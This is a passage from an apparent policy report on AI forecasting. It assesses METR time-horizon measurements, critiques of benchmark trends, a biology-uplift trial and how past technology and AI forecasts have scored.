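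A change of pace in the combined index, such as the near-doubling after April 2024, is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a speed-up could easily have gone undetected. But the three measures that showed a speed-up draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically, and developers have deliberately concentrated on them, so the acceleration may be smaller elsewhere.

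Reducing a model to one number also hides its particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Google models did the reverse. A ministry worried about one capability, such as finding flaws in software, should look at tests of that capability as well as the index.

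### How METR measures a time horizon

Most ministers can't interpret an index value of 2.65, but they can easily picture "a task that takes an engineer two hours". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon for this reason. The work, done at METR, had four stages.

The researchers first assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, all of which a computer could mark. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took seconds. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster.

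Then the researchers paid skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 21 tasks with no usable human time, the researchers estimated the length.

Next, each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

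chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

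Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a second attempt will probably succeed where the first failed. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

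The choice of curve matters most at the extremes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, and describes the result as a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with β set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long.

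| Length of task | METR's curve | Half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 60 hours | 20% | 3% |

An agent that can do a 12-hour task half the time is reliable only on much shorter ones. For an attacker who needs to break into one of a hundred companies, a 20% success rate may be enough. A hospital that wants an agent to handle its prescriptions needs a success rate far above 95%. METR does not publish horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

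METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. People had timed only five of those 31. The doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 from 109 to 89. Much of this drop came from the new mix of tasks. The models had not changed, but METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper.

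### From 4 minutes to 12 hours

The Government Office for Science cites a 180-fold rise in the horizon, from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one roughly every three months, which is even faster than METR's post-2023 trend.

Projecting forward ten months from February 2026 shows how much depends on the rate.

| Doubling time | Projected horizon in December 2026 |
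|---|---|
| 7 months | 32 hours |
| 4 months | 68 hours |
| 3.1 months (from the two endpoints) | 115 hours |

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is between the first two projections and far below the third.

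The comparison is rough. METR dates each horizon by the model's release date, so a fair projection would cover somewhat less than ten months. Over eight months, the first two rates give 26 and 48 hours, and 40 hours still lies between them. The new suite also has longer and more open-ended tasks than the old one, and changing the suite can shift a model's horizon by half.

The two endpoints mislead mainly because each is a noisy estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. The doubling time would be 3.6 months if the true value was 5.3 hours, and 2.3 months if it was 66 hours. The starting date matters just as much. In METR's revised data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A calculation that starts in March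 2023 therefore begins from nearly the same horizon as the government's but covers an extra year, so it gives a doubling time of 4.6 months instead of 3.1.

A fitted line uses all the models in between, so one lucky or unlucky measurement moves it less. In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for prices, only the endpoints count, because a price is known almost exactly and a shock to it carries over into later years. By contrast, an error in measuring one model's horizon has little bearing on how the next model will perform, so averaging over many models helps. Some errors affect all models together, for example when the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be easy. Kwa and colleagues point out that such errors raise or lower the whole line without changing its slope, and they are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

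Even a fitted line assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the models' results how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The government's series starts at 4 minutes, inside this flat stretch, so nearly three of its seven and a half doublings were easy. The flat stretch may also explain some of the apparent acceleration since 2023.

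### Where high scores overstate useful work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs because the instructions are complete, nobody else is involved, and a computer can check the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than under automatic checks. For example, code that passes every test can still be too badly organised to maintain.

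The human timings also come from outsiders. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, an experienced member of staff could finish a 12-hour task in about 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

Judgement is a further weakness. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At Epoch AI, Hong gave six models real tasks from the institute's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an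 employee, including the two models that rank highest on its capabilities index.

Developers' own records show the same unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports company figures showing that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models, so an average would not describe any of these jobs well.

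In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used such records to make the broadest criticism of the trend measures. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons and compared them with success rates inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam used the best model of September 2026 instead of matching the models, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

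The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the gap. An agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of nearly three hours. If its 80% horizon were only 12 minutes, its success rate would decline far more gradually with task length than it does on METR's tasks. This may be because some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible as stated, an objection that Naam also discusses. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent that completed 90% of the others would succeed only 77% of the time and would not reach 80% at any task length. The gap at 50% is smaller but still large, at roughly three hours compared with a working week.

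Leading benchmarks also often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. METR's 2026 suite had so few tasks beyond the best models' reach that METR labelled any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated when the 12-hour estimate came out. A saturated test can hide progress as easily as exaggerate it, because it cannot distinguish a very good model from a better one.

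Training to the test can make benchmark scores overstate a model's general ability. In the crudest form, test questions leak into the training data, which METR tries to prevent by keeping many of its tasks private. In a subtler form, developers train on thousands of tasks that resemble the benchmark, which improves the model at that kind of work and perhaps at little else. Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent this, because developers know that METR tests software skills.

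### Wrong about the level, right about the slope?

METR's researchers accept most of these criticisms. They write that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude. But they argue that the rate of growth has held up much better than the absolute numbers.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messy tasks but improved on them about as fast as on clean ones. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, against 207 for the 50% horizon. On SWE-bench Verified, an independent benchmark built from real software problems, growth was also exponential, and faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, including failed attempts. Plausible errors could move the horizons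 by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The re-analysis could not rule out that METR used better people for harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the slope.

If METR's trend line has the right slope but overestimates the level, real work would follow the same trend with a delay. A tenfold overestimate equals 3.3 doublings, or a delay of about 14 months at 131 days per doubling and about 23 months at 207 days. Naam's factors of 33 and 133 would mean delays of roughly 22 and 30 months at the faster rate. Even with the longest of these delays, there would still be a case for starting now on a law that takes three years to pass.

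Naam rejects the assumption behind this calculation. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, so on Naam's account the gap is widening and the delay grows every month. Four months of data from one company is a very short record, and a mix of possible and impossible tasks would hold down the 80% figure however capable the models were. But Naam is right to question the assumption, because almost all the evidence for a steady slope comes from tasks that a computer can mark, and no one has yet published several years of results from ordinary work.

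For now, the fourth premise is well supported for software, mathematics and other work with checkable answers. In fields where success depends on judgement, projections from compute or benchmarks should have a wide range and a later date.

### From useful work to effects in the world

An AI system can do useful work and still change little, because the work is usually one step in a longer process. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured what better models add when people remain in charge. The study randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February 2026 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between model generations, but it comes from a small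 pilot study of a single task with an easily measured result.

The gains shrink at later stages of the process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what a program should do, review the code, test it and persuade others to use it. If coding had taken up a little over a third of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else unchanged would raise releases by about 30%. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's researchers also write more code and run more experiments with AI, but the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either.

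The last step matters even more for dangerous capabilities, because governments prepare for harm rather than for test scores. In 2025, developers worried that AI could help novices make biological weapons, partly because models answered difficult laboratory questions well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices do the laboratory work itself. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a set of biology procedures in a real laboratory, with or without AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

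The trial is good evidence that access to models with high scores on written questions did not make novices competent in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Participants with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual procedures. A pooled estimate put their chance of success on a typical procedure at 1.4 times that of participants without AI, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

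The trial's participants used models whose time horizons on software tasks were a few hours at most, and the best models have since reached about a week. Nobody can infer from that growth how much more a novice could now do in a laboratory with a model's help, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing what has gone wrong. A government that needs to know would have to pay to repeat the trial with current models and enough participants to detect a modest effect.

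## How forecasts of technology and of AI have scored

The fifth premise in the case for planning from trends is that the capabilities continued growth would bring are plausible. Past forecasts offer a way to test this. If forecast technologies usually arrived by about the stated date, planners have reason to take the next projection seriously. The direction of past errors also matters, because preparing for a capability that never arrives wastes money, while dismissing one that does arrive may leave an agency with no defence ready.

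### Older forecasts, graded afterwards

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied predictions from academic, industry and government documents. The project, done for the US Defense Department, began with 310 forecasts that the researchers could check and later grew to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). For the larger round, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but did not determine the outcomes of more than half of them.

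*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a two-year forecast by about seven months.

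Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when an event would happen. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to describe events that did happen, though often with the wrong date. Events were as likely to happen later than predicted as earlier.

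This is only moderate evidence that extrapolating trends is more accurate than asking experts, because the forecasters chose their own methods. A forecaster with twenty years of data on chip speeds will extrapolate. One asked about an untried weapon has to consult a specialist, and that question is harder to answer by any method.

Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found much higher accuracy over longer periods. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), averaging 0.76.

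Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the forecasts were graded. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have robotic scout vehicles by 2020, and the first one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as correct, because the vehicle existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because it came fifteen years early and their rule allowed an error of seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also needed only a tested prototype, anywhere in the world, to count a technology as existing.

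Neither figure covers technologies that nobody predicted, so a forecaster can score well by predicting only likely developments and still miss the most important ones. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation of their own study and of the field, since a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may suffer a catastrophic surprise.

Forecasts about information technology did better than others in every study that compared them. In Kott and Perconti's sample, statements about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. An earlier study, Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, eight experts rated each forecast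 on a five-point scale. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed the difference to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. AI has such trends too, which is some reason to expect forecasts about it to do better than the average for all technologies.

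Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. For example, one from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Most forecasts give no level of confidence, so we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was 50% or 90% sure. There is also usually no baseline showing how a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. Without one, a hit rate means little, because anyone can score well with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will keep growing.

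### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of older AI predictions. They started from a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950 and used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed.

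A predicted date that stays about twenty years away in every decade contains little information. But most of the 95 dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could test whether the predictors agreed with each other but not whether most of them were right. The predictors also meant different things by human-level AI, seldom gave probabilities, and were self-selected, since they had chosen to publish their views.

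Surveys of researchers reduce this self-selection because the organisers invite everyone who has published at certain conferences. The answers still depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

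The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the estimate from a survey held only a year before. Large revisions in one direction are a warning sign, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now. Good forecasts should therefore move later about as often as they move earlier. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved earlier over about five years. That suggests forecasters were consistently too slow to revise their dates, although all three kinds of forecast were revised in response to the same few AI models.

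### A tournament with probabilities and baselines

A 2022 tournament avoided several of the problems that Muehlhauser described. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests on world events). They answered 172 questions with numbers and dates, and 38 of the questions now have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

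Four of the questions were about AI. Three were about how well language models would score on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI system reached that level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
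|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| General knowledge benchmark score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reading benchmark score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If an event given a 9.7% probability happens, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since such events should happen about one time in ten. Four unlikely outcomes are stronger evidence of error. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. But a single technology that improved faster than expected could produce all four, and the chance could then be as high as 2.3%. The results could therefore reflect anything from one large mistake to four separate ones.

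The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress, so they did not simply disbelieve in fast technological change. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 respectively.

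The tournament also provided the missing baseline by comparing forecasters with simple rules. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. Many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple rules. Even so, the tournament gives more direct evidence for extrapolation than Fye and colleagues' work, because all the forecasts were on the same questions.

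### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, compared many recent forecasts with events in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, as Todd often had.

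| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts, late 2025) | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
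| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd had not expected a score of 97% until 2030, so progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast, which was already more optimistic than most.

The programming result deserves less weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of contest programming problems. The median expert had expected that score for 2030. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025, so the experts'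 forecast was too low, but each problem on a 15-problem set is worth nearly seven points.

The longest published 80% time horizon more than doubled while the panel was still answering. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd dates the result to April, probably because METR plots each result at the model's release date.

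The experts' median of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months from the survey's starting point, close to METR's rate for the whole record. METR's faster rate, a doubling every 131 days, would have given nearly 6 hours, which was Todd's own forecast. The same experts' median forecast for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would reach eight hours in November 2026 at the faster rate, and around the end of January 2027 if it doubled every 196 days. Progress would have to slow sharply for the 2030 forecast to be right.

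### A mathematics forecast that missed by 28 years

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in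 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Other forecasters missed by less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

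Todd had assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and many mathematicians would have agreed. A trend in benchmark scores could not have shown whether he was right, because no benchmark at the time measured how close a model was to an original proof. The episode therefore supports extrapolation less strongly than the FrontierMath result does, but it does count against dismissing a capability because it seems to need a special kind of insight.

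It is also the most extreme answer in a long survey, and people remember it because it was so wrong. The average error across all the questions would be smaller.

### AI 2027 and the most likely year

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. They called it a scenario but said their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to grade it.

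Critics often treated 2027 as the date by which the writers expected such systems. The writers later explained that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, was somewhat later. The mode and the median can be years apart, as in this invented example.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
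|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | – |

The mode is 2027, the single most likely year, and the median is 2030. Under this forecast, there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen by the end of 2027. Forecasts of when a technology will arrive often have this lopsided shape, because the technology cannot arrive in the past but may be delayed for decades. A minister who mistakes the mode for the median will plan for too early a date.

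Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, according to an assessment that Todd cites. At that pace, something the scenario places two years after publication would happen about three to ten months late. Todd therefore counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although many readers had thought it wildly aggressive. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

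The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also made the assessment and had to decide which events to compare and how to weigh them. The assessment covers only the early part of the scenario, and the first eighteen months could not show whether progress later speeds up as drastically as the group describes.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes many of the errors to uncertainty about which trend to follow. Todd's article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, says that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, and Todd often chose a forecast about halfway between the two trends.

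Over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by 8 and the faster one by 38. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 17, less than half the faster trend's. Choosing the midpoint is reasonable when both trends are equally credible, because it limits the worst possible error. It also makes some error almost certain, since progress was likely to follow one trend or the other. This forecast came out too low, but that does not show that the method was foolish.

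Many forecasters also expected fast growth to fall back towards its long-run average. This assumption is often sound, which is why damped trends improve sales forecasts. Here it made the forecasts worse because growth stayed fast. Todd admits to also giving too little weight to the possibility that growth would accelerate further.

Another mistake was to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. If the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster can extend that trend in several ways.

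| Months since the first score | Adding 2 points every six months | Doubling every six months | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 18 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 24 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 36 | 14% | Impossible (128%) | 60% |

When capability rises at a constant rate, a benchmark score follows an S-curve, the same logistic curve that Ho and colleagues use to combine benchmarks. A forecaster who extrapolates early scores in percentage points may expect a benchmark to last for decades, when steady progress can bring the score to 60% within three years. Todd made this mistake and reports forecasting better after correcting it. An S-curve fitted to early scores can also mislead, because the whole curve depends on a rise such as 2% to 4%, which may come from one or two extra correct answers.

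Some forecasters started from old numbers. In a survey for 2025, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The old starting figure accounts for roughly half of the error, a factor of about 1.36, and faster growth than expected accounts for the rest, a factor of about 1.40.

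### Forecasts that were right or too fast

That survey is also the best counterexample to the claim that everyone underestimated AI. The newsletter AI Digest recruited its 421 participants, who forecast several measures for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
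| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for 2026. They were less reliable about wider effects, such as revenue and public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high" during 2025, which it did.

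These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Within the group, those who expected such machines later did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. The forecasts looked only about one year ahead, which probably helped everyone.

Company leaders often predicted that advances in AI would come sooner than they did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five of its eleven cases by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The failures it lists include Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. These five cases are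 a poor sample because they were chosen for being prominent. Grading by a strict deadline also gives a forecast that was a few months late the same mark as one that was decades out. Todd measured the delay instead and found that what company leaders promised in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and total employment by now. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and it has, even though benchmark scores rose faster than expected. This fits the pattern from the last section, in which gains on tests lead to smaller effects in the world. A government that had used benchmark trends to predict mass unemployment by 2026 would have been wrong.

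The economist Tyler Cowen was right, or very nearly, about how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. In 2025 he expected it to take one or two years, while the statistician Nate Silver expected 10 to 15, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In another contest that summer, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to be significant, though people took the top four individual places (Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

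### How much one fast period can prove

The recent record covers about four years, and most of the detailed comparisons cover less than two. In that time one change, training models to reason with reinforcement learning, raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together. A forecaster who did not foresee it was wrong on many questions at once, so counting those questions separately makes the evidence against forecasts of slow progress look much stronger than it is.

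Todd's choice of forecasts to review adds a further bias. Todd wrote the review in the same month that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. Someone reviewing forecasts in late 2024, when many commentators thought progress had stalled, might have selected different ones and reached a different conclusion. LEAP avoids some of this bias by fixing its questions in advance, but its panel includes only people who agreed to take part, and few of its longer-term forecasts have reached their resolution dates.

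Forecasters may also overcorrect. Those who now allow for acceleration will overestimate progress if investment falters, just as a projection from OpenAI's 2018 compute trend was nearly 2,000 times too high. Fye and colleagues found no general tendency for technologies to arrive earlier or later than forecast, and the people who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated hydrogen. Repeated errors in one direction are a reason to check for a common cause, such as an outdated starting figure, but they don't justify making every forecast date earlier by a fixed amount.

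Capabilities forecast from trends mostly arrived, and usually no later than the slower trend implied, which is the important result for the fifth premise. It holds for tasks with checkable answers over one to four years. It is weak evidence about capabilities that no benchmark measured, and weaker evidence still about effects on society. Planners can reasonably treat a capability as plausible when the slower of two credible trends reaches it within the planning period, and should not rule it out when only the faster one does.

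The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

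## When a plausible capability justifies preparation

The sixth premise in the case for planning from trends is that a plausible capability with large consequences justifies proportionate preparation. Planners can use past forecasts to judge roughly whether a capability is plausible, but not to decide how much to spend preparing for it. That depends on what a measure costs, how much harm it would prevent and how long it takes to put in place.

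### Possible, plausible and probable

A capability is possible if nothing known rules it out. This definition is of little use for planning because it covers almost anything imaginable. A capability is probable if it is more likely than not to arrive within the planning period, so calling it probable is a forecast. For the sixth premise, a capability is plausible if a measured trend would produce it within the planning period and nobody has identified an obstacle that would stop the trend first.

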